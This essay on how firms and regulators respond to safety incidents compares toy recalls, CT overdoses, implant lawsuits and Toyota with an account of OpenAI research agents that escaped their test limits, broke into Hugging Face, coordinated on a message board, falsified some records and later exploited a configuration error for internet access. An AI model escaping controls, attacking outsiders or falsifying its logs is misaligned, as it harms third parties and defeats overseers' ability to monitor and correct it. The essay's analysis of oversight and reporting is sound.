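A study of toys provides better evidence. In 2007 American regulators announced a wave of toy recalls, many over lead paint, and almost all the recalled toys came from China. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) compared sales of the types of toy a manufacturer had recalled with sales of its other toys. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed sales of all the manufacturer's toys equally. Sales of the recalled types fell, but the loss did not spread to the manufacturer's dissimilar toys.

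After the 2007 toy recalls, manufacturers that had recalled nothing also suffered large losses of sales, and a 2009 working paper by Freedman and colleagues found a similar spillover in toy companies' share prices. Parents seem to have avoided a kind of toy rather than a brand, a reasonable precaution since they could not tell which factories had used lead paint. According to NBER's *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls*, the alarm also led to a federal product-safety law in 2008.

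Buyers may group companies for reasons less related to a shared danger. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the scandal reduced other German carmakers' annual sales in the United States by 34.6 percent, and that buyers valued these companies' cars at $2,057 less on average. The scandal involved deception rather than a disputed fault, so it is a poor guide to what happens when nobody knows why a product failed.

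Rivals can also benefit from a competitor's trouble. Research has found that medical device recalls encouraged innovation at competing firms, while drug withdrawals discouraged it. Harm is more likely to spread to rivals when people know little about how safe those rivals are. This tends to happen when an industry is young, has few rules or uses the same practices throughout, and all three are true of AI.

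### What happened after the CT overdoses

In the Los Angeles case, the hospital had reconfigured a CT scanner to get a better view of blood flow in the brain. The scanner then gave the dose its new settings called for, and the hospital did not notice for more than a year. The Food and Drug Administration found about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals. It concluded in October 2010 that the manufacturers, GE and Toshiba, had not broken its rules. But it also suggested design changes, such as a warning when the dose was too high, which might have alerted the hospitals to their mistake.

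The same argument can arise when someone gives an AI agent unsafe instructions or removes its safeguards. The comparison is inexact because the press reported from the start that hospital staff had made the error, whereas people disputed the cause of Toyota's accelerations for years.

The share of patients who believed that a CT scan could raise their lifetime risk of cancer rose from 3 percent in a 2002 survey to 25 percent in a 2010 survey. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, measured how doctors, hospitals and manufacturers responded, using a different comparison group for each.

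| Outcome | Affected group | Comparison group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent applications | Radiation-safety features of scanners and X-ray machines | Other features of the same machines | Up 110% |
| Patent applications | The same safety features | MRI and ultrasound, or medical implants | Up 56–87% |
| New products submitted to the FDA | Diagnostic devices that emit radiation | Other medical devices of moderate risk | Up 30% |
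| Scans of Medicare patients | CT and other high-radiation scans | MRI and ultrasound, or ordinary X-rays | Down about 20% |
| Installations and major upgrades | CT scanners | Chest X-ray machines | Up 25% |

The 110 percent figure compares eight classes of safety patents with 132 other classes. Each safety class gained about 1.8 applications a year, on top of the 1.6 it would otherwise have had. The accidents may have reduced patenting in the other classes, so the second row uses different technologies for comparison. Galasso and Luo also tried leaving out every firm that patented both radiation safety and implants. That removed more than half of the safety patents, and the increase was still 36 percent. The evidence that safety patenting rose is strong, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the comparison.

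The estimate for new products is less certain, since chance would produce one at least that far from zero about 7 percent of the time. But nearly all of the increase came from applications that mentioned the radiation dose, as you would expect if the accidents caused it.

Scanning fell more in California and Alabama, where the six hospitals were. But the drop became large only in 2012, and the increase in patents became statistically clear only in 2013. Research takes time, but a gap of two or three years leaves more room for other causes. These figures also don't show how many of the missing scans would have helped the patient.

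### Why safer scanners reached the market

Manufacturers quickly added simple features such as dose displays and warnings, which the FDA had suggested and the industry association wrote into its standards. They also revived a more ambitious technique called iterative reconstruction. A CT scanner builds an image from X-ray measurements taken at many angles. The standard method calculated the image directly, so less radiation meant a worse image. Iterative reconstruction starts with a guess and corrects it repeatedly, which can reduce the dose by up to 90 percent.

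Engineers had known about the technique since the 1970s but had shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to produce one image slice, compared with 30 seconds for the standard method. Even with modern computers it was slower, and the images looked so artificial that radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to them. Hospitals had little reason to accept these drawbacks until patients and doctors began to worry about radiation.

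Neither the FDA's suggestions nor the industry's standards called for iterative reconstruction, so regulation is a poor explanation for its return. Faster computers might have brought it back eventually, in which case the accidents mainly hastened its return. Congress held a hearing and considered a bill to require certification for the staff who operate such machines. The bill had 134 sponsors but never became law, so the accidents evidently changed the industry's products without a new federal statute.

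Siemens and Philips also increased their safety work, although they did not make the scanners in the FDA's investigation. Patients feared radiation rather than GE, so hospitals buying Siemens scanners wanted low doses too. One imaging centre in Minnesota advertised the low doses of its Siemens machine, and its chief of radiology called this "a real selling point". Investors had expected less spillover. GE's share price appears to have fallen on the news of the overdoses, but the share prices of the other leading manufacturers did not.

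The largest firms gained most. Safety patenting rose by 280 percent at the five biggest manufacturers and by 110 percent at smaller ones. GE and Siemens, the two leaders, adopted iterative reconstruction in 2010, while Hitachi, the smallest of the five, did so in 2015. Large firms could spend more on research and already had the sales networks to market the results. Brookings adds that large firms could use a safety improvement across more products and that a few big companies can agree on a standard more easily than many small ones. The biggest companies' market shares grew between 2011 and 2013, although that alone does not prove the accidents were the reason.

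### When patients sued the suppliers

Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of its implants broke apart in patients' jaws. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Each implant contained about five cents' worth, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from them in total. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but that this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

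DuPont stopped selling material for any permanent implant, including types that had never failed, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers. Even some chip manufacturers refused.

As a result, implant patenting fell by about 35 percent relative to other medical devices. Galasso and Luo excluded jaw and breast implants from this figure because both had also led to mass lawsuits. Patients' fears do not seem to have caused the decline, because the number of implant operations did not clearly fall. American firms also lost ground to foreign ones, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States.

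In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that had no part in designing or making an implant. Within about five years, patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices, but it did not rise above that level to make up for the lost years. DuPont's own research on these plastics did not decline, because implants had been such a small part of its business.

### Why the two outcomes differed

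Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, use a simple model to explain when the threat of lawsuits encourages innovation. A firm can keep selling its old product or try to develop a new one. For each product, *b* is the expected profit before any legal costs and *r* is the probability that the product injures someone. *H* is what an injury is likely to cost the firm in lawsuits and lost reputation. The firm's best level of effort, measured as the chance that development succeeds, is:

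Effort = (*b*<sub>new</sub> − *b*<sub>old</sub>) + (*r*<sub>old</sub> − *r*<sub>new</sub>)*H*

Suppose a new product would add 0.1 to profit and reduce the probability of injury by 0.1. If *H* rises from 1 to 3, the firm's optimal research effort doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. For a second product that would add 0.3 to profit but increase the probability of injury by 0.1, the same rise cuts optimal effort from 0.2 to zero. Greater legal risk therefore moves research towards safer products, provided the firm can make one.

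The scanner manufacturers could make a safer product, and hospitals would pay for it. The courts had cleared them, so they avoided years of defending themselves. DuPont could not make jaw implants safer, because it neither designed nor made them. It could only keep selling or stop, and the possible profit was tiny compared with the cost of a lawsuit. The main difference is whether the company that bears the risk can reduce it and earn enough to make that worthwhile.

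Lawsuits against the makers themselves had a milder effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 percent less likely to submit a new product of the same type to the FDA. Other makers of that type of device also slowed down, but by less. Patenting did not fall, and the flow of new products recovered soon after the litigation ended, so the lawsuits seem to have delayed these companies' products without ending their research. The devices that companies introduced during and after the litigation were also safer.

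### How far this applies to AI

Like the scanner manufacturers, AI developers design the product and can change it. Some improvements may also be easy to make. In OpenAI's own tests after the Hugging Face break-in, for example, its models were far less likely to attack computer systems when they ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. If customers responded to an incident by paying more for safer AI, the largest developers would probably supply it first, and they might gain market share as GE and Siemens did.

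But AI customers may not create the same pressure. Hospitals can compare radiation doses before they buy a scanner, but there is no equally simple measure of how likely an AI agent is to escape its controls. The hospitals' own patients also received the radiation, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed a company that was not using them, so OpenAI's customers had less reason to pay for a safeguard. The CT result is therefore more relevant to a chatbot that gives its users dangerous medical advice than to an agent that attacks outsiders.

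The implant result applies best where a large company sells a general-purpose product to many small ones. Galasso and Luo say it could naturally apply to AI, because start-ups may go bankrupt after a serious failure and leave injured people to sue the supplier. The chip manufacturer Nvidia earns most of its revenue from AI, so it could not abandon that market as easily as DuPont abandoned implants. It might still refuse to sell to a small and risky group of customers, such as makers of surgical robots.

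An AI developer can be the supplier. Suppose a start-up pays a developer $5,000 a year to use its model in a therapy chatbot, and each year there is a 1 percent chance of a lawsuit that would cost the developer $2 million. The expected cost is $20,000 a year, so the developer would do better to refuse all such customers unless it could raise the price or identify the careful ones. Start-ups might then turn to open-weight models, much as foreign implant makers relied on other suppliers.

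A developer that faces lawsuits over therapy chatbots can train its model to respond better to suicidal users instead of leaving the market. DuPont lacked that option because its plastic did not determine how a jaw implant worked, whereas a model largely determines what a chatbot built on it will say. The developer's choice will depend on how much the improvement costs and how much it earns from therapy chatbots.

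## How firms can prepare

OpenAI had an incident plan before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May, outlines how staff would assess a safety incident, find its root cause and work out which authorities to tell. But the leaders of the July response did not know about warnings other staff had seen weeks earlier. A written plan is evidently not enough. No study seems to have compared firms that prepared for an incident with firms that did not. Most of the evidence comes from single cases, in which factors other than preparation may have mattered more.

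### Records that an outsider can check

Both the Toyota and OpenAI disputes have lasted partly because important records were missing or private. The 2005 Camry stored no pre-crash data, and the public still does not know who at OpenAI approved the restart of testing on 7 July. An AI developer should keep at least:

- the exact version of the model, with its instructions and settings
- the model's written reasoning and every action it took
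- each alert, with the time and the names of the staff who saw it
- each decision to stop, continue or restart, with the reasons

The model's logs help investigators work out what it did and why, but they also need the records of alerts and decisions to find out whose choice let it do harm.

Staff should copy the evidence before they repair anything. On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised software service offline and preserved its storage. The later rebuild wiped the agents' message board from the working system, so without that copy the company might have lost evidence of how the agents cooperated. Firms also need to prevent the model from editing its own records, because METR found that agents had falsified parts of some records.

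Logs cannot prevent harm if nobody looks at them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, described paying close attention to logs as "101 of agent monitoring", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads".

Good records clearly make it easier to establish what caused an incident. There is no comparable evidence that they protect a firm's reputation, and they may reveal that managers were careless.

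### Access for outside investigators

A firm should agree on the terms of an outside investigation before an incident, because afterwards it has a reason to exclude awkward questions. METR's review did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or internal investigation had worked. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nearly all public knowledge of the break-in comes from four sources. Two of them, a report and a conference talk, came from OpenAI.

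OpenAI has since started a pilot that could help. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors of OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover scope, on-site access, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The pilot is too new to show whether an assessor could publish something OpenAI wanted to keep private. An agreement covering incidents should also let investigators question managers about their decisions.

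### A person who can stop the system

Johnson & Johnson's chairman, James Burke, put one executive, David Collins, in charge on the first day of the Tylenol crisis. Collins flew to the subsidiary that made Tylenol with a lawyer, a public relations aide and a security officer. Moore reports that he also sent a lawyer he knew in Chicago to the medical examiner's office because he wanted his "own eyes and ears on the scene". Burke soon took over the response himself and left other executives to run the rest of the company. This is only one successful case, and the firm had plenty of money and was not responsible for the deaths.

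OpenAI's published rules said less about emergencies. Its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, gave the chief executive or a delegate the final decision on releasing a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group could make recommendations but not block a release, and the board could reverse the decision. These rules offer little guidance to an engineer who sees an alert at night. On 27 June 2026, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

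OpenAI now says its incident plan will specify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. The person who approves a restart should not be someone waiting for the test results. Firms also need to reassign these powers explicitly when they reorganise. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) records that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups.

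### Rehearsals

The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lists "Deprioritize safety drills" among its changes. OpenAI wanted to concentrate on continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack a system's safeguards. Red-teaming can find a hole in a sandbox, but only a drill tests whether people pass on a warning and act on it. Poor communication between teams was part of the problem in 2026, so a drill might have exposed it.

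The Tylenol case shows that a firm can respond well without having rehearsed. At a planning meeting a few weeks before the poisonings, Burke asked what would happen if something went wrong with a brand like Tylenol, and nobody could think of anything.

A realistic drill would begin with an ambiguous alert outside working hours, since OpenAI's outage began on the July 4 holiday. Observers could time how long the warning took to reach someone with the authority to order a shutdown. They could then check whether the records survived and whether the order stopped every copy of the model. OpenAI found one version still active four days after it thought it had stopped them all.

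OpenAI says its new Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). This speed would have saved little time in the summer, when staff took weeks to decide to stop.

### Whether to pause

The first decision after an incident is usually whether to keep the system running while staff investigate. A firm should pause if:

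*s* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Here *s* is the chance that the fault is systemic, meaning that it could cause the same failure elsewhere. The chance that a systemic fault causes another such failure during the inquiry is *r*, the resulting loss is *L*, and the cost of pausing is *C*. The values below are illustrative.

| Situation | *s* | *r* | *L* | *s* × *r* × *L* | *C* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
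| Starting example | 0.2 | 0.3 | $2 billion | $120 million | $50 million | Pause |
| Recurrence is less likely | 0.2 | 0.1 | $2 billion | $40 million | $50 million | Continue |
| Pausing costs more | 0.2 | 0.3 | $2 billion | $120 million | $150 million | Continue |
| The firm pays a quarter of the loss | 0.2 | 0.3 | $500 million | $30 million | $50 million | Continue |
| One-day pause of an internal test | 0.01 | 0.01 | $2 billion | $200,000 | $100,000 | Pause |

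The last row shows that a short pause that causes little disruption can be worthwhile even when a serious recurrence is very unlikely. OpenAI's new monitoring rule applies the same reasoning. After the most serious kind of alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule would have suited the July tests because no customer depended on them.

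Staff should repeat the calculation as they learn more. If another period of inquiry has the same cost and chance of recurrence as in the starting example, the firm should stay paused until *s* falls below about 8 percent ($50 million ÷ (0.3 × $2 billion)). If a fault that is not systemic has only a 1 percent chance of being followed by another failure in that time, a second failure raises *s* from 20 to 88 percent by Bayesian updating (0.06 ÷ 0.068). The second crash of a 737 MAX and the agents' second escape on 8 July were both evidence of this kind.

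A firm that counts only its own losses will pause too rarely. Its sum leaves out whatever it will not have to pay for, which may include:

- the victim's cost of investigating and repairing the damage
- harm to the victim's own customers
- injuries and deaths, beyond what a court awards
- distrust and new rules that affect other developers

A small firm also cannot lose more than it owns. In the starting example, a firm with $100 million in assets would have an expected loss of at most $6 million, so it would continue even though the expected harm to everyone was $120 million. But a pause could also endanger outsiders if it meant switching off a system that a hospital relies on, though stopping a research run does the public little harm.

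Unlike Johnson & Johnson after its recall, few firms publish what a pause costs. Burke said it was hard to convince the subsidiary's managers that the parent company did not care about the expense. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) does not give the cost of the company's two-week halt to some training, but it estimates that the expanded monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

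OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. By its own account, OpenAI was now much more willing to pause than it had been in July.

The probabilities in such a calculation are guesses, like the FAA's assumption about how reliably 737 MAX pilots would respond. But writing the numbers down at least lets managers see which assumption they disagree about.

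### What to say in the first days

If victims can still protect themselves, a firm should tell them first. It should tell regulators as soon as it has the basic facts, and the law sets deadlines for some reports. The first report should include the worst facts already known, since Cruise paid penalties after its early reports omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

The first public statement can describe what happened, who was affected and what the firm has stopped. It should list what the firm does not know and give a date for the next update. The firm should not rule out a cause unless the evidence already does, or it may have to retract its assurances, as Toyota did.

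OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI added dated updates to its original announcement, so readers can see how the account developed.

OpenAI was slower to say when people would learn more. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report three days after its admission but gave no timeline. Its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before because the investigation was still under way. A specific date might have reduced the pressure, though nobody seems to have tested this.

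### Arguments against full candour

Lawyers often advise a firm to say little because plaintiffs and prosecutors can use its statements against it. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins said that if he had committed computer hacking, lawyers would have written his press release. OpenAI's own reports may help California's case against the company, which suggests that the risk is real.

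Under Toyota's agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, *Toyota Motor Corporation* (2014), prosecutors could use everything the company had told them against it if it broke the agreement. Toyota also could not contradict its admissions in later lawsuits, but it did not have to hand over confidential legal advice. A firm can likewise publish facts while keeping its lawyers' assessment private.

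Concealing an incident can save a firm money if discovery is unlikely. Suppose disclosure would add $100 million in legal costs, while concealment would add $1 billion if someone discovered it. Concealment would then cost less on average whenever the chance of discovery was below 10 percent. The usual reply to lawyers who advise silence is that concealment costs more than disclosure, and Toyota's largest penalty was indeed for misleading the public. But this evidence is biased, because firms that hid an incident successfully do not appear in the record.

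Outsiders are likely to find out when an AI agent attacks another company, because the victim has its own records. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If an agent misbehaves only inside its developer's network, outsiders may never find out, so the developer has much less financial reason to disclose the incident.

Early accounts contain mistakes, such as Johnson & Johnson's denial during the Tylenol poisonings that there was cyanide on its premises. Moore thought the company's openness made up for any damage to its credibility, but the error was small and the company corrected it quickly. A firm can reduce the risk of such mistakes by describing only what it has observed and leaving causes until later. Waiting for a complete account would have been worse in the Tylenol case, since people needed to know at once which capsules to avoid.

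Publishing technical details could also help attackers, so a firm can tell the software's maker about a flaw first and publish the details once a fix is available. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's software, one of those OpenAI's agents had used. Secrecy also creates a security risk, because other possible targets cannot defend themselves against a method they don't know about. OpenAI said it was sharing preliminary findings "to help defenders understand what happened", as quoted by Common Dreams.

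These replies support telling people early about the events and the danger, but not publishing every detail at once. Candour alone does not make a system safer. David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, said he would celebrate when AI companies stopped putting his life at risk, not when they told him about it.

### Findings, corrections and fixes

Once the inquiry is over, the firm should publish what it found about its own decisions as well as about the machine. It should correct earlier statements in the places where people first read them. Toyota's agreement with prosecutors is a useful model for checking such statements. It required an independent monitor to review whether the company's procedures kept its public safety statements accurate and got accident information to its engineers. Any firm could set up the same checks before a prosecutor requires them.

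On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing misaligned model behaviour. OpenAI published six reports with it and introduced a new internal process for raising safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Employees can propose an incident for disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. OpenAI's leadership appoints that group's members, so the company still controls what the public learns. California already accuses OpenAI of not disclosing most of its incidents.

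Competitors need the findings too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have also revealed cases in which models under test accessed real organisations. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

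Sharing a fix with competitors can be in a firm's own interest, because distrust of one developer spreads to others. American nuclear utilities cooperated on safety after Three Mile Island. It is less clear how much sharing would help AI developers, since a fix for one company's systems may not work on another's.

### What developers promised in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's published promises became more specific after the break-in.

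| Preparation | April 2025 | May 2026 | August–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to act | Chief executive or delegate decides on releases | Response teams contain incidents | Plan will specify who can pause work and approve a restart |
| Testing the response | Drills get lower priority than red-teaming | Review after an incident "if needed" | Automated tests of barriers; alerts page staff at any hour |
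| Outside scrutiny | Outside tests of some models, "when available and feasible" | Outside experts advise on risks | Four organisations begin assessments |
| Disclosure | Test results for major releases | Reports to authorities where the law requires them | Voluntary reports on misaligned behaviour |

Other developers made different promises in 2025. Google DeepMind said it would aim to inform governments if a model reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards. Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included procedures for pausing training and responding to stolen models. It was the only one of the three policies that committed a company to rehearsing its procedures, although that does not show that the rehearsals took place or worked.

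These policies mainly covered what a model might be able to do and whether a company should release it or keep developing it. They covered accidents during testing in much less detail. The *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models with the highest level of dangerous capability. The research model behind the break-in was never meant for release, so much of the framework did not apply to it.

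OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue any major training run. It also includes guidelines for investigating misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI calls initial and expects to change.

Developers can also withdraw their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that no longer committed it to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. Earlier, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the 2025 version "isn't much of a commitment" because it gave the company so much discretion to decide how much assurance was enough. OpenAI's newer promises are more specific about who must act and how quickly, so outsiders with access to its records could check whether it keeps them.

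## How regulators and legislators can prepare

California's AI safety law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but state officials decided it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A better-prepared authority would have the power to make companies report such incidents and to stop a system before anyone knows what caused the incident. It would also have investigators who can obtain the evidence, and draft rules ready.

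### Who must report what

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations or have begun to. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophe occurs, generally meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
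- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe (tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count)

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, but the Act does not take effect until January 2027.

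The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Updates are due every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

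| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers whose models have some presence in New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office |
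| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*Both state laws also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.*

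### One incident under three laws

Suppose that in December 2026 a Californian developer is testing an unreleased model. An agent gets into the network of a blood-testing laboratory that operates in California, New York and Ireland, and deletes thousands of results. Nobody is hurt, but restoring the results takes three days and costs $4 million. The laboratory says the agent stole a password and hid its actions, but the developer says a contractor put the password in the agent's instructions by mistake.

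California would probably receive no report. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply, and that depends on the disputed question of whether the model was deceptive. The developer is the first to decide that question. Even if it concluded that the agent had hidden its actions from staff, it could still argue that the incident did not show a higher risk of catastrophe.

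New York's Act would not yet apply. After January, its reporting period would start sooner than California's, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start it, but the developer could give the same reasons for not reporting.

The European code is better suited to incidents whose cause is disputed, because its deadlines start once a company knows its model was involved and reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. But the AI Act mainly concerns models on the EU market, and some lawyers think its research exemption covers internal tests. A developer that has not signed the code also has no fixed deadline for reporting.

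| Change to the imagined incident | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code, if it covers the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probably no report | Probably no report | Within 5 days |
| A patient dies after a delayed result | Report only if the developer accepts that it lost control and that this caused the death | Report once it has reason to believe both | Within 10 days for the death, 5 for the breach |
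| Logs show that the agent hid its actions from staff | Report only if this shows a higher risk of catastrophe | Same condition, shorter deadline | Within 5 days |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the state laws require a developer to know whether a model was deceptive or dangerous before it reports, even though the report is supposed to help officials find this out. The paper proposes requiring reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures instead, even when nobody is harmed. A law could, for example, cover any case in which an AI system exceeds the limits its developer set and reaches someone else's computers, because people usually know this has happened long before they agree on the cause.

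Even the reports California receives may contain little information. The law requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first, then a full account once the company has contained the problem.

California's penalties for failing to report an incident are weak. A developer that expected a report to cost it $5 million in lawsuits would save money by staying silent, even if it were certain to pay the maximum $1 million fine. The EU's limit is 3% of turnover, so a company with €20 billion in turnover would risk a €600 million fine.

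Checking compliance is harder still. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the summary lists no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether any went unreported.

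### An investigator that does not assign blame

When the NTSB investigates an air crash, it lets the manufacturer, the airline and the unions contribute engineers and data. They may not send lawyers or insurers, and the board alone decides the probable cause. The board can also punish a participant that breaks its rules. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information about a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX, because Boeing had briefed journalists without permission.

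People should speak more freely to an investigator who is not trying to punish them, and the findings can help other companies avoid the same failure. An AI version would need legal power to:

- order a company to preserve evidence as soon as an incident becomes known
- obtain logs, alerts and records of staff decisions
- question managers as well as engineers
- run an exact copy of the model in the same conditions

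Investigators need the power to rerun an AI agent many times because agents behave differently from one run to the next. If an agent escapes its limits once in 200 runs on average, investigators who repeat the test 100 times have a 61 percent chance of seeing no escape (0.995<sup>100</sup>). With 1,000 runs, the chance falls below 1 percent. Investigators therefore need the model and a lot of computing power as well as the logs.

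Part of this already exists in European law. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system involved in an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand information about general-purpose models and access to them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But the Commission can also fine the companies it questions, so they have a reason to be guarded.

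Nguyen and colleagues' criticism of OpenAI suggests an objection to this approach. A body that avoids blame might spend its time on why a model misbehaved and excuse the managers who ignored warnings. That need not happen, since the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash described Uber's poor supervision in detail. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of damages suits but does not protect the underlying facts, so an attorney general could still subpoena the same logs. A company's lawyers might therefore tell staff to say little to investigators or the attorney general. Nobody has tested how candid AI developers' staff would be.

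### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA began to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. It works as follows:

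1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
2. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read it and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA removes the names and returns a slip that proves the person reported.
4. It warns the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards and adds the anonymous account to a public database.
5. If the FAA later finds that the person broke a rule, it waives the penalty, provided they reported within ten days and had not broken the rule deliberately. Accidents and crimes do not qualify.

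A database of voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, and the warnings in it can go unheeded. After the first 737 MAX crash, an American captain submitted a report to one such database calling the aircraft's manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The press found the report only after the second crash.

The closest AI equivalent of the United crew's near miss may be the episode in late May 2026, when OpenAI staff saw agents with forbidden internet access, weeks before the break-in. An engineer who wanted to warn other companies had no reporting system like NASA's. SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report a breach of the law or a danger linked to catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences reports will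 have. Europe's code treats near misses as supporting information in a report on a serious incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, so a near miss alone does not trigger a report.

A second kind of reporting covers harms that occur once the public is using a product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends this "adverse event" reporting for AI and points out that agencies may already have the authority to act on what they learn. A medical regulator, for example, might not need an AI law to act against a diagnostic tool that gives dangerous advice.

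### Cost, secrecy and expertise

A broader reporting duty would produce more reports, but probably a manageable number. If five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, roughly the number California alleges occurred at OpenAI, and each report took two days to assess, the work would occupy about four people. Full investigations cost far more. The NTSB, with around 400 staff, spends roughly $140 million a year. An AI body could limit its costs by investigating only a few incidents, and it could charge the industry, as New York's Act makes large developers pay for the office that oversees them.

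Companies fear that reports will leak trade secrets or help attackers. Critics of SB 53 object that it discloses too little, since the public cannot request the reports and even legislators may see only redacted copies (CalMatters, 2025). An investigator could see everything and publish its conclusions, but withhold technical details until companies have fixed the flaw. Officials also need a safe way to share reports with one another. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using a platform that state financial regulators already have.

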